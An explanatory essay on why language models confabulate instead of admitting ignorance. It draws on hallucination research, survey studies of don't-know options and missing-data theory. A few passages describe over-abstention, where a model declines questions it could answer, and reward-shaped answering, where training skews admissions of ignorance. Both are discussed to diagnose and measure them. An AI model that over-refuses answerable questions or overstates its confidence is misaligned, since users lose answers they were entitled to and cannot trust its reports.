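# Teaching language models to say "I don't know" when their training text rarely admits ignorance

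## What it takes for a language model to say it does not know

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, write just as fluently when they lack the answer to a question as when they have it. A model that lacks the answer can abstain, which means declining to answer for that reason, for instance by writing "I don't know". Or it can confabulate, which means giving a plausible, specific and false answer as if it were correct. Most papers call this "hallucination".

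In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI. The prompt told the model to reply with a day and a month if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so the model gave a date in the requested format each time without knowing the answer. The later version of the work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports that three chatbots gave different wrong answers when asked what the letters PGGB stand for: a term from statistics, a fund on the New York Stock Exchange and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

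To speak of a model "knowing" something is shorthand here. It means that the model reliably produces the right answer when someone asks.

### How a model comes to answer questions

A language model is trained on a corpus, a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the word that did come next gets a higher probability. It does this by lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so confident misses are penalized most. Nothing in this procedure separates true statements from false ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that no sentence in the corpus is labeled true or false and that the model is given only examples of fluent language.

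Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. After "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" it will most likely write a date, because dates follow such words in the corpus. Large base models rarely misspell, because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have no pattern from which a model could work out one it has not learned from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind would remain even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

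Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the same next-word training on example conversations, each with a question and the reply they would like to see. Much of what an assistant writes about itself comes from this stage. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted phrases of this kind in public training sets. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but it is common in post-training sets, the examples developers use afterwards. The frequency of more ordinary phrases also changes. "I don't have time" is three or four times as common as "I don't have access" in two pretraining corpora, but "I don't have access" is about seven or nine times as common as "I don't have time" in two post-training sets. An assistant's modest wording about its limits therefore probably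 owes more to these later examples than to anything people wrote on the web.

In reinforcement learning, usually the last stage of training, the model writes its own answers, so it needs no examples to copy. A person, another model, or a program that checks the result scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### A signal, the words, and a reason

To say "I don't know" honestly, a language model needs an internal signal that it lacks the answer, the ability to put that signal into words, and something that makes it choose those words over a guess. If it gives a false date instead, the user cannot tell which of these was missing.

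DeepSeek-V3 may well have had a signal that it did not know the birthday. A model that knew it would have given the same date each time, and three different dates suggest a probability spread thinly over much of the calendar, although no single reply showed this. Kalai and colleagues used the same idea in a simple procedure in which a model answers twice, is asked whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. They tested it on four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with 4,326 short factual questions. It reduced both errors and correct answers for all four models. The procedure does not catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

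A language model can register that a subject is unfamiliar without expressing uncertainty in what it writes. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small base models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. It measured how improbable each model found text on unfamiliar subjects, and separately counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps" in the model's own writing. The models found text on unfamiliar subjects less probable, but they did not hedge more when writing about those subjects. GPT-2 Small, the English model, used such phrases in 5.0% of its continuations on familiar subjects and 3.7% on unfamiliar ones, a difference well within chance. Classical Chinese is full of formulas like "this foolish minister does not know", which courtiers used as a courtesy, and the Chinese model reproduced them even on subjects that were common in its training text. Yet when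 a prompt had the envoy Zhang Qian present the art of flight at court, the model expressed no doubt and wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased.

The paper's universal conclusion from this goes too far. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion. Giving odd wording a low probability is also weaker than a signal of ignorance. But the finding fits next-word training, which teaches a base model to hedge where the writers in its corpus hedged.

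An assistant can get the words for admitting ignorance from an instruction in its prompt. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) prefaced each question with an instruction to reply only "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. This needs no further training, but it requires a model that follows instructions, which base models often do not.

A model also needs a reason to say "I don't know." If a test gives that answer the same zero as a wrong date, a guess with one chance in 365 of being right scores better on average. Changing the scoring helps only to a degree. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models how a question would be scored, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. Yet when the penalty was three or nine times the reward for a right answer, all four ended with negative scores and would have done better by abstaining on every question.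 The models had both the words and a reason to abstain, so the problem must lie in their signal of uncertainty or in how they used it.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with ignorance

Researchers often use "abstention" to cover more than saying "I don't know". *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as any refusal to answer and gives three grounds for it: something is wrong with the question, the model is not confident enough, or an answer would conflict with human values. The first and third grounds do not require the model to be ignorant. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may know how, and a model asked "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" should reject the question, which requires knowing that he won only one.

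Test scores for abstention can include more than admissions of ignorance. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), the automatic grader's instructions count "I don't know" as abstention, along with making assumptions or pointing out problems in the user's question. That is sensible if the aim is to catch models that try to answer unanswerable questions. But a model could score well under this rule by being good at spotting faulty questions, and still invent a birthday whenever someone asks for one. Measuring abstention from ignorance requires questions that have an answer the model might not know.

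### Whose ignorance the sentence reports

Most sentences in a corpus stay true when somebody else repeats them. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whether a geographer or a model writes it. But whether "I don't know" is true depends on the speaker. Someone who writes on a forum that she doesn't know the capital of Australia may be telling the truth, but her reply becomes false when it is copied by a model whose training text contains the answer thousands of times. The copied reply describes what the writer doesn't know, which may be entirely different from what the model doesn't know.

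Imitating human text can also teach a model to answer when it does not know. A person who puts a date of birth in an obituary usually has the date to hand. A model trained on many obituaries learns some of the dates, but it also learns to put a date there whether or not it has one. According to the Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, this is a general problem with behaviour cloning, which trains a system to reproduce what human experts did, because the human "may know more or less than the model". The model learns to assert things it has no basis for when the human knows more, and to withhold answers it could have given (over-abstention) when the human knows less.

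To write a true "I don't know" for a model, someone first has to find out what that model knows. The right reply also differs between models, so an admission that is true of one model may be false of its successor. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori: a small model that knows no Māori can say it does not know, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. The exception is a question that nobody could answer, where a human writer's "I don't know" is also true of the model.

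In the formal model of Kalai and colleagues, every question has two kinds of valid reply, the right answer and "I don't know", whoever is speaking. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would therefore make no errors. This convention is reasonable for counting false statements about birthdays, but it doesn't count the false statement the program would make about itself each time it said "I don't know" to a question it could have answered.

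### Counting answers, errors and abstentions

When a model may abstain, its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The first two models in the table below are invented. The other two are OpenAI models, with figures that OpenAI reports for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that the test's grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

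| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model (invented) | 5 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 0% |
| Bolder model (invented) | 72 | 8 | 20 | 80% | 10% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 48% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% | 76% |

The cautious model makes no errors to the bolder one's eight, but few people would want to use it. Which model is better depends on how bad an error is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The cautious model then scores 5 and the bolder one scores 72 − 8*L*, so the bolder model is better when *L* is below 67/8, or about 8.4. The penalty for a wrong guess at an acronym is surely lower than that, but the penalty for a wrong figure for the number of people an elevator can carry may well be higher. Of the two OpenAI models, o4-mini is more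 accurate, but gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher once *L* exceeds 2/49, or about a twenty-fifth of what a right answer earns.

The trade-off persists in newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test the company launched in October 2026, reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which with the other published figures works out to roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was about 69%, although its risk, the share of wrong answers among those it gave, was only about 25%.

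Coverage and risk also do not show whether a model abstained on the right questions. The cautious model in the table may be able to answer very few questions correctly, or it may be able to answer as many as the bolder model and have abstained on 67 it would have got right. The only way to find out is to make it answer the questions it declined.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model and less so after reinforcement learning. Good calibration makes abstention easier but doesn't guarantee it. A model that gave each of its answers a 24% chance of being right, and got 24 in 100 right, would be perfectly calibrated,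 but its confidence could not be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Three views on the remedy

Researchers disagree about where to intervene. Some would change the training examples, typically by finding the questions a model gets wrong and fine-tuning it to answer those with "I don't know". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this risks making the model abstain too much. Others would change how the model's outputs are scored, either in training or in the tests developers use to compare models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does this in training, by giving "I don't know" its own reward. Still others would let the model answer, then withhold the answer if a separate confidence score is too low. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares this approach with training with rewards.

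## What surveys show about "don't know" answers

Survey writers have long had to decide whether to offer a don't-know option, an explicit choice such as "don't know" or "no opinion". If they leave it out, the interviewer records "don't know" only when a respondent volunteers it. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *No Opinion Filters*, call this the standard form. Some researchers think that omitting the option leads people without opinions to invent them, while others think that including it lets people who do have opinions avoid the effort of working them out.

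The dispute has led to decades of experiments on how people choose between giving an answer and admitting they have none. Most of the questions ask for opinions, which have no right answer, so the results are limited evidence about a model that makes up a person's birthday.

### Opinions that people make up

The political scientist Philip Converse started the argument in the 1960s, when he concluded that many survey respondents had no opinion on the questions they answered and had picked a side at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Converse used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to *Nonattitudes*, a review of this research by Smith (1981), answers to questions about government policy correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5 over two years, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Converse doubted that so many people had changed their minds, because the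 totals for and against each policy hardly moved. Changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas they should have matched less well if opinions had drifted over time.

Converse's "black-and-white" model divides respondents into those with a fixed opinion and those who in effect toss a coin at every interview. Suppose 80 people in 100 are tossing coins, the most extreme estimate Smith mentions. Between two interviews, about 40 of them change sides and about 40 repeat their answer by chance. The other 20 people repeat their answer because they have a fixed opinion. So about 60 people look consistent, and about two-thirds of them are guessing.

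A third interview tests the model. The 40 who changed sides should give answers unrelated to their previous ones. The answers of the other 60 should correlate at about one-third, because 20 of them always repeat their answer and 40 answer at random. Converse's prediction of this kind from the real data was almost exactly right for a question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and close for the others.

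The interviewers said at the start that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion about everything, and they asked whether the respondent had an opinion on each question before taking an answer. If Converse was right, many people still guessed.

Other researchers attributed the changing answers in the same interviews to the questions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague wording can make a person with a steady view answer differently on different days, and Robert Erikson rejected a literal reading of the black-and-white model in 1979. Smith thinks people range from having no view, through having weak or confused views, to having settled opinions. This is more believable than a sharp division. Someone who has never thought about power companies but dislikes big government is not answering at random when she says that business should run them.

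More direct evidence comes from experiments that give a random half of the sample a question with a don't-know option and the other half the same question without it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that the option typically raised the share of don't-knows by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, and 4.7% said "don't know" without the option and 22.4% with it. *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options*, a set of course slides on survey design, lists eleven such studies, in which 9% to 24% of respondents took the option, with an average of 16%. Hippler and Schwarz count the effect among the most reliable findings about question wording.

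Researchers call these options filters. A weak filter adds "or don't you have an opinion on this?" to the end of the question. With a stronger filter, researchers first ask whether the respondent has an opinion. With the strongest, they ask whether she has thought or read much about the issue, which gives her a respectable reason to say no.

But a filter experiment cannot show whether the 16% would otherwise have made up an opinion or given a real one, which they withheld once they saw an easier answer. To rule out real opinions, researchers asked about laws that respondents could not have known.

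Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% offered an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked a sample from the Cincinnati area about an invented Public Affairs Act, and 33% took a side. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that in both studies the share fell to around one in ten when the interviewer first gave people the chance to say they had no opinion.

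Some reports of such studies give much higher figures. The course slides list ten studies of obscure or fictitious subjects, in which an average of 42% of respondents gave an opinion. Three studies, with figures of 70%, 70% and 97%, raise that average considerably, and the other seven average about 26%. One of the 70% figures dates from 1947 and is probably from the poll on an invented "Metallic Metals Act", whose result Schuman and Presser found to be apocryphal. A better estimate for questions without a filter is that about a quarter to a third of respondents give an opinion.

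The invented opinions were not random, which counts against Converse's idea that people answer as if tossing a coin. Many people who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act assumed from its name that it was meant to fight inflation, and supported it for that reason. Their reasoning was sound, but the premise was false, because the act was about bank regulation. Smith distinguishes this kind of inference from mistaking the law for another one, which seems to be rare, and from picking an answer blindly to avoid saying "don't know".

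Sturgis and Smith found similar guesswork in Britain in 2006. They asked each person about one of two bills that did not exist. Of those asked about the Monetary Control Bill, 15% supported or opposed it, compared with 11% for the Agricultural Trade Bill. These figures are probably lower because people could also answer "neither support nor oppose", which between a fifth and a quarter did. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the agricultural bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries, then a prominent issue.

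They also looked at who invented opinions. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so, while those who did well in a three-question political quiz were less likely to, although the difference by quiz score was statistically clear only for the agricultural bill. For that bill, interest also had a larger effect when the interviewer asked about interest before asking about the bill. Someone who has just claimed to follow politics may find it awkward to admit she has never heard of a bill before Parliament.

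Studies of imaginary laws show that people can invent opinions, but they don't show how often people do so on real issues. In one Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, yet 25% did not know whether it was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. But an opinion may need very few facts. As Smith points out, a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing what the current one is.

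### Opinions that people do not bother to work out

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a different explanation, that people may say "don't know" because they are "satisficing", or giving a merely acceptable response to save the effort of working out a better one. He borrowed the word from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for settling on an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

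The theory starts from how a careful respondent would answer a question. Suppose an interviewer asks whether the government should keep the federal estate tax. The respondent has to go through four stages, and at each one she may have a different reason for saying "don't know". The table follows the account in the course slides, with the tax as an example.

| Stage | What the respondent does | What "don't know" may mean |
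|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Works out what the estate tax is | The question is unclear |
| Memory search | Recalls what she has heard or thought about it | Nothing came to mind |
| Judgment | Weighs those thoughts against each other | They conflict, or are too few to decide on |
| Response | Matches her judgment to the answers on offer | None of the answers fits |

If nothing comes to a respondent's mind, pressing her for an answer can only make her invent one. If she says "don't know" for another reason, some encouragement might bring out a meaningful opinion, according to the slides.

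A person who satisfices puts in less effort. In weak satisficing, she goes through all four stages carelessly, and may take the first answer that seems reasonable or agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. In strong satisficing, she skips the memory search and the judgment, and looks in the question for an answer she can give without them. "Don't know" is ideal because nobody is likely to ask her to defend it. She might also choose the middle of every scale.

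Krosnick argued that respondents are more likely to satisfice when a question is harder, and less likely when they have more ability or motivation. He modeled the likelihood roughly as difficulty divided by the product of ability and motivation. On this account, a clever person who is bored may satisfice even on easy questions, and a conscientious one may get through hard questions that someone less willing would not.

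The theory accounts for several findings that are hard to explain if "don't know" simply means ignorance. People say it more often late in a long questionnaire, although they are no more ignorant by then. The slides report that only about 20% of those who say "don't know" to a question today will say it again tomorrow, even though some people are reliably more prone to it than others. In a 1993 study by Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg, people who said "don't know" when it was offered later took sides on related questions that didn't offer it. Those answers correctly predicted 76% of their votes in a referendum, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would achieve on a choice between two equally popular sides.

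Smith's older review also contains evidence that many people who answer "don't know" have thought about the issue. Interviewers for the 1956 election survey recorded that, on average, 60% of those who took no side had no opinion and 34% were unsure or said that it depended. With a slightly different question format in 1960, the figures were 53% and 41%. Other people may say "don't know" because they are shy, want privacy, or need time to think.

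Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) reported the main test of the theory in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*. They analyzed nine experiments from three household surveys, each comparing questions with and without a no-opinion option. If people who choose that option have no opinion, removing it should make them guess, which would make the data noisier. If they are satisficing, removing it should make them put in the effort to answer, and the data should be about as good as before.

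As the theory predicts, the no-opinion option appealed most to people with the least education, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive skill, and to people who put little effort into their answers. People also chose it more often for questions late in the survey, and more often when they answered in secret than when they answered aloud, since secrecy gave them less reason to look careful.

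Removing the don't-know option did not measurably lower the quality of the data. Krosnick and colleagues tested quality by checking whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, and whether their answers responded sensibly to a change in the question. In an experiment described in the slides, which used the second test, interviewers described a program to prevent oil spills and asked people whether they would pay a certain amount towards it. The amount varied at random from person to person. People who are guessing should ignore the price, but the price affected answers as much without a don't-know option as with one.

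Many survey organizations left the option out for this reason. The advice in the slides is "Never, ever, ever, under any circumstances offer a DK option". Interviewers should press people who say "don't know", and accept the answer if they repeat it.

This advice is stronger than the evidence supports. Both tests can detect random answers, but the studies of imaginary laws had already shown that people seldom answer at random. A woman who supports the Monetary Control Act because she dislikes inflation will probably support it again next month. Smith noted in 1981 that answers about fictitious laws would presumably be fairly consistent over time. Somebody who has never thought about oil spills may also prefer a cheap program to an expensive one. The results of Krosnick and colleagues therefore show that people do not answer at random when they aren't offered a "don't know" option, but not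 that they had an opinion before the interviewer asked.

The slides reply to this with the example of someone who knows nothing about Chad but answers a question about American aid to Chad from her general view of foreign aid. A pollster can learn from her answer how she would probably react if the issue came up, and members of Congress may well decide how to vote on such aid in the same way. This is a good defense for opinions, because someone can work out an opinion on the spot and still hold it as her own.

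### What online surveys changed

The experiments behind the 2002 paper date from around 1990, when interviewers asked the questions in person or by telephone. Most polls now run online, where respondents see only the answers listed on the screen. They can usually skip a question, but they can't tell an interviewer "I'm not sure" and have it recorded.

In late 2022, Elkjær and Wlezien asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies (*Estimating public opinion from surveys*, 2024). A random half saw a "don't know" option, and they chose it or skipped the question 2,868 times out of 19,240, or 15% of the time. On the estate tax, 38.5% of them chose "don't know". The other half didn't see the option but were told they could skip any question, and they skipped only 10 times out of 19,240. This suggests that letting people skip questions does very little to get them to admit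 they don't know.

The survey asked some questions twice, once with a "don't know" option and once without, so a person who had said "don't know" about the estate tax later had to choose between keeping it and eliminating it. One respondent wrote to the researchers to complain of having learned nothing about the tax in between, and asked them to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

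If people guess at random when they can't answer "don't know", their guesses should pull the result towards an even split. If they have real opinions that resemble everyone else's, the balance of opinion should stay the same. Elkjær and Wlezien found little evidence to favour either explanation. Across all eight questions, the result was only 1 percentage point closer to an even split without the option, which could easily be chance.

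The results were different for the 18% of respondents who could answer at most one of five factual questions about politics. They divided almost evenly over the estate tax when they had no "don't know" option, but when they had one, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax. Their answers on an infrastructure law and on abortion shifted in the same way, but by less. Three of the eight questions gave significant results, and chance alone would be expected to produce less than one, so some of these people probably were guessing. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the balance did not shift in the expected direction, and well-informed respondents gave much the same balance of opinion with or without the option.

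Elkjær and Wlezien also found that people felt surer of their answers when the survey let respondents say "don't know". The difference averaged 0.2 standard deviations and reached 0.6 for the estate tax. They take this as evidence against satisficing, or choosing "don't know" to save effort, because they see no reason satisficing would produce the difference. That conclusion seems too quick. People with weak opinions have to work harder to state them, so they are also the most likely to choose "don't know" to save effort, which would raise the average confidence of those who still answer.

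Pollsters who only want to know which side is ahead can perhaps ignore the effect of don't-know options. Van de Maat (2019), in *Comparing Survey Experiments*, also found in three experiments that don't-know options and filters increased the number of people without a recorded opinion but seldom changed the balance among the rest. But in Elkjær and Wlezien's survey, offering the option lowered the average share of the whole sample that supported a policy from 67.3% to 58.8%, and three policy positions lost their majority.

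Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) reports experiments on how people answer when they can't say they don't know. Pew had noticed that people skip questions much less often online than with an interviewer. So it asked online panels in the United States and Australia about foreign leaders, and let half of each sample answer that they had never heard of the person. Without that option, 34% of Americans said they had "some confidence" in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and 42% said "not too much". With it, those shares fell to 20% and 25%. The shares with a lot of confidence or none at all barely changed.

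So a large part of the mild opinion about Modi came from people who, given the chance, said they had never heard of him. Similarly, when Pew asked Australians to rate Chinese universities, the share calling them average fell from 47% to 33% when people could say they were not sure. People without an opinion had evidently chosen the least committal answers. Pew is now inclined to offer the option in its online surveys, at least on subjects many people know little about.

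### The "don't know" that looks like an answer

Many survey questions offer a middle answer such as "neither agree nor disagree". This answer is literally true both of someone who has weighed the arguments and found them balanced and of someone who has never heard of the issue. In *Middle alternatives revisited*, Sturgis, Roberts and Smith asked people who had chosen it what they meant.

Interviewers for the study visited 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Each person answered one question, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. "Don't know" was not on the card, but the interviewer recorded it if anyone said it. Those who chose the middle answer then had to say whether they had no real opinion, had an opinion "right in the middle", or meant something else. After the researchers sorted the last group's explanations, they found that people with no opinion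 gave 79% of the middle answers on the European Commission, 84% on nanotechnology and 69% on modified food.

The effect on the totals is large. When asked about the European Commission, 29% of respondents openly said "don't know" and 30% chose the middle answer. Counting the hidden don't-knows as well raises the share with no opinion to about 52%. The survey would otherwise have missed almost half of the people with no opinion, even though the interviewer recorded their answers correctly.

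Sturgis, Roberts and Smith think that people who hid their lack of an opinion in the middle answer were saving face. These people reported more interest in politics or science than those who admitted at once that they had no opinion, although for nanotechnology the difference just missed statistical significance. If they had been satisficing, we would expect the reverse, since people who care about a subject should be more willing to think about it. The result fits the findings on imaginary bills, where interested people were also the most likely to give an opinion.

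Offering "don't know" as an option did not stop people with no opinion from choosing the middle answer. In a second survey, a random half of respondents saw "don't know" on the card. On the question about the European Commission, this raised the share who openly said "don't know" by 7 percentage points, but the whole increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. Just as many people chose the middle answer with the option as without it, and just as many of them had no opinion. The option also left the middle answers unchanged on the question about modified food.

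The follow-up question listed "I don't really have an opinion on this issue" first, so a tired respondent could choose it just to finish. Some of the hidden don't-knows may therefore be people who took the easy answer both times. The researchers also picked obscure subjects on purpose, so the proportions would be lower for abortion or taxes. Even if the true figures were half as large, the middle answer would still be a poor measure of neutrality.

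The option greatly reduced mild answers in Pew's survey but not middle answers in the British one. One likely reason is that the British respondents faced an interviewer, while people alone at a screen can admit that they have never heard of Modi without anyone knowing. Krosnick and colleagues had found that people choose "no opinion" more readily in secret. The questions also differed. "Some confidence" is a false answer from someone who has never heard of Modi, but someone with no view of the European Commission can truthfully say "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied", so she has less reason to give that answer up. Pew has not yet tried the explicit option on low-profile subjects in its face-to-face and telephone surveys.

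Whether to offer the option also depends on how hard the question is. Ghassim's *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* reports experiments run in 2021 with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Offering the option caused some satisficing (giving an easy answer to avoid effort), but it was more useful for more demanding questions. The increase in don't-knows was largest for questions of fact.

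### From respondents to language models

The number of people who say "don't know" depends on whether they see the option, how embarrassing it is to choose it, and how much work it saves them. It may therefore be much lower than the number who don't know the answer, as it was for the estate tax, or it may include many people who could have answered.

Instructing a language model to reply "I don't know" when unsure is much like offering survey respondents that option. The instruction can change how often the model abstains without changing what it has learned. Two models' abstention rates are therefore hard to compare if only one model was given the instruction, just as Pew could not simply compare a country where respondents saw the option with one where they didn't.

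The comparison between survey respondents and models is only an analogy when it comes to embarrassment and effort. There is no good evidence that a model confabulates to avoid looking foolish, and it does not get bored towards the end of a test, but its training can produce similar behavior. If the people who score its replies prefer confident answers, training will make it admit ignorance less often. If "I don't know" earns a reward too easily, the model may learn to say it in place of answers it could have given. The second case looks like satisficing, but the remedy is to change the reward, since encouraging the model to try harder may not help.

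Survey experiments show what people do when they are expected to answer a question, but most writing does not start that way. A respondent who has agreed to a survey is under some pressure to say something, which is why so many made up an opinion about a law they had never heard of. The people who wrote a model's training text did have reputations to protect and better things to do, but they were not being interviewed. Someone who sees a question about that law on a web forum can read on without answering.

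The case against don't-know options is also stronger for opinions than for facts. The woman who works out a view on aid to Chad from her view of foreign aid has given a usable answer. The chatbots that worked out a meaning for the letters PGGB also built a plausible answer from the wording of the question and what they had learned about other things, but they were wrong. Krosnick's argument for pressing people to answer depends on their having something in mind that the answer can express. A model that has never learned a person's birthday has no date to express, so pressing it will only produce a guess.

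The survey researchers' methods apply to language models better than their explanations do. A developer can detect over-abstention by making a model answer the questions it declined, much as Gilljam and Granberg did with voters. This is easier with a model than with people, because the developer can start each attempt without the earlier "I don't know" in the model's context.

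## Why people who do not know leave few written traces

When someone posts a question on a public forum, a thousand people may open the page, but only a handful reply. Many of the others leave because they don't know the answer. They have no obligation to say so, and nothing on the page shows that they were there. A language model later trained on that page gets only the question and the replies.

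Statisticians have a theory of what missing responses do to a survey, and most of it carries over to written text.

### How answers go missing

The statistician Donald Rubin laid the foundations of the theory of missing data in 1976. It starts from the reason an answer is missing. For example, a survey that asks people for their income may get no answer from some of them.

If a computer fault deletes a random tenth of the answers, those answers are "missing completely at random". Everyone's answer had the same chance of disappearing, so the remaining ones still represent the whole sample, and the researcher loses only some precision.

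Now suppose that older people skip the question more often than younger ones, but among people of the same age, rich and poor skip it equally often. Statisticians call these answers "missing at random", even though the gaps follow a pattern, because the pattern depends only on age, which the researcher knows for everyone. She can correct for it by giving extra weight to the older people who did answer.

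Missing answers are much harder to correct for when people skip a question because of what their answer would be, as when high earners prefer not to state their income. Survey researchers call such answers "missing not at random", or informative nonresponse. Weighting by age will not fix the problem, because the researcher would have to adjust for the same answers that are missing.

Let *Y* be a person's answer, let *X* be what the researcher knows about everyone, and let *R* = 1 if the answer is recorded. Answers are missing completely at random if P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) is the same for everyone. They are missing at random if this probability depends only on *X*, and missing not at random if it depends on *Y* even among people with the same *X*.

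Replies on a forum are missing not at random, meaning that whether someone replies depends on what they would have said. Many silent readers don't reply because they don't know the answer, and would have said so if made to reply. Others know the answer but are busy, or see that someone has already given it. So silence doesn't prove ignorance, but people who don't know are surely more likely to stay silent.

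### Two forums with the same replies

Forum replies can be a very misleading guide to how many readers know the answer. In an invented example, a thousand people read each question on each of two forums. On forum A, 200 of them know the answer. On forum B, 800 know it, but they are less likely to reply than those who know on forum A, while those who don't know are more likely to guess. For simplicity, all guesses in this example are wrong.

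| Per question | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who know the answer | 200 | 800 |
| Share of them who post it | 10% | 2.5% |
| **Right answers posted** | **20** | **20** |
| Readers who don't know | 800 | 200 |
| Share of them who post a guess | 2% | 8% |
| **Guesses posted** | **16** | **16** |
| Share of them who post "I don't know" | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| **Admissions posted** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

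The 0.8 is an average, meaning four admissions for every five questions. On forum A, 80% of readers don't know the answer, yet only 0.8 of the 36.8 replies, or about 2%, admit it. Anyone who treated the replies as a fair sample of readers would conclude that nearly everyone had an answer. On forum B, only 20% of readers don't know, but the replies are exactly the same. Neither a person reading the forums nor a model trained on their text could tell them apart, however much text there was.

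For each question, the text supplies three numbers, which are the right answers, the guesses and the admissions of ignorance. These depend on four unknowns: the share of readers who know, *k*, and three rates of replying. Those who know must post answers at a rate of 0.02/*k*, and the others must guess at a rate of 0.016/(1 − *k*) and admit ignorance at a rate of 0.0008/(1 − *k*). Since nobody can reply more than 100% of the time, *k* must lie between 2% and about 98%, but any value in that range fits the text.

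In the late 1980s the economist Charles Manski began to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. He works out what the result would be if the people who did not respond were all one way, and then if they were all the other, so he doesn't have to assume anything about them. In the example, 20 readers have shown that they know the answer and about 17 that they don't, which leaves 963 silent. If none of the 963 know, then 2% of all readers do, and if all of them know, 98% do. The true share must lie between these bounds, but they are so far apart that they are nearly useless. Calculating them also requires knowing how many people read the page, which a corpus rarely includes.

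In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman tried to correct for missing data by modeling why they were missing. Economists can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people who could earn very little are less likely to take one. Heckman wrote one equation for the wage a person could earn and another for whether that person works, and allowed the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. If they are, the average wage among workers differs from what the wage equation alone predicts, and the researcher can estimate the difference and remove it. This method is reliable only if something affects whether people work without affecting what they could earn. The researcher also needs data on the people who don't work.

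A forum's archive usually leaves out the readers who never replied. To account for them, the site would need a list of its readers and something that makes them more likely to reply whether or not they know the answer, such as an email to a random half of them.

When people who don't know stay silent, the remaining answers are also harder to judge. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) analyzed 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" to a question explained about half of the variation in how confident the others were on average. So a pollster who sees many don't-knows has reason to suspect that many of the people who did answer were unsure too. Someone reading a forum can't make that inference, because they can't see how many people read the question and didn't know the answer.

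### Questions that nobody answers

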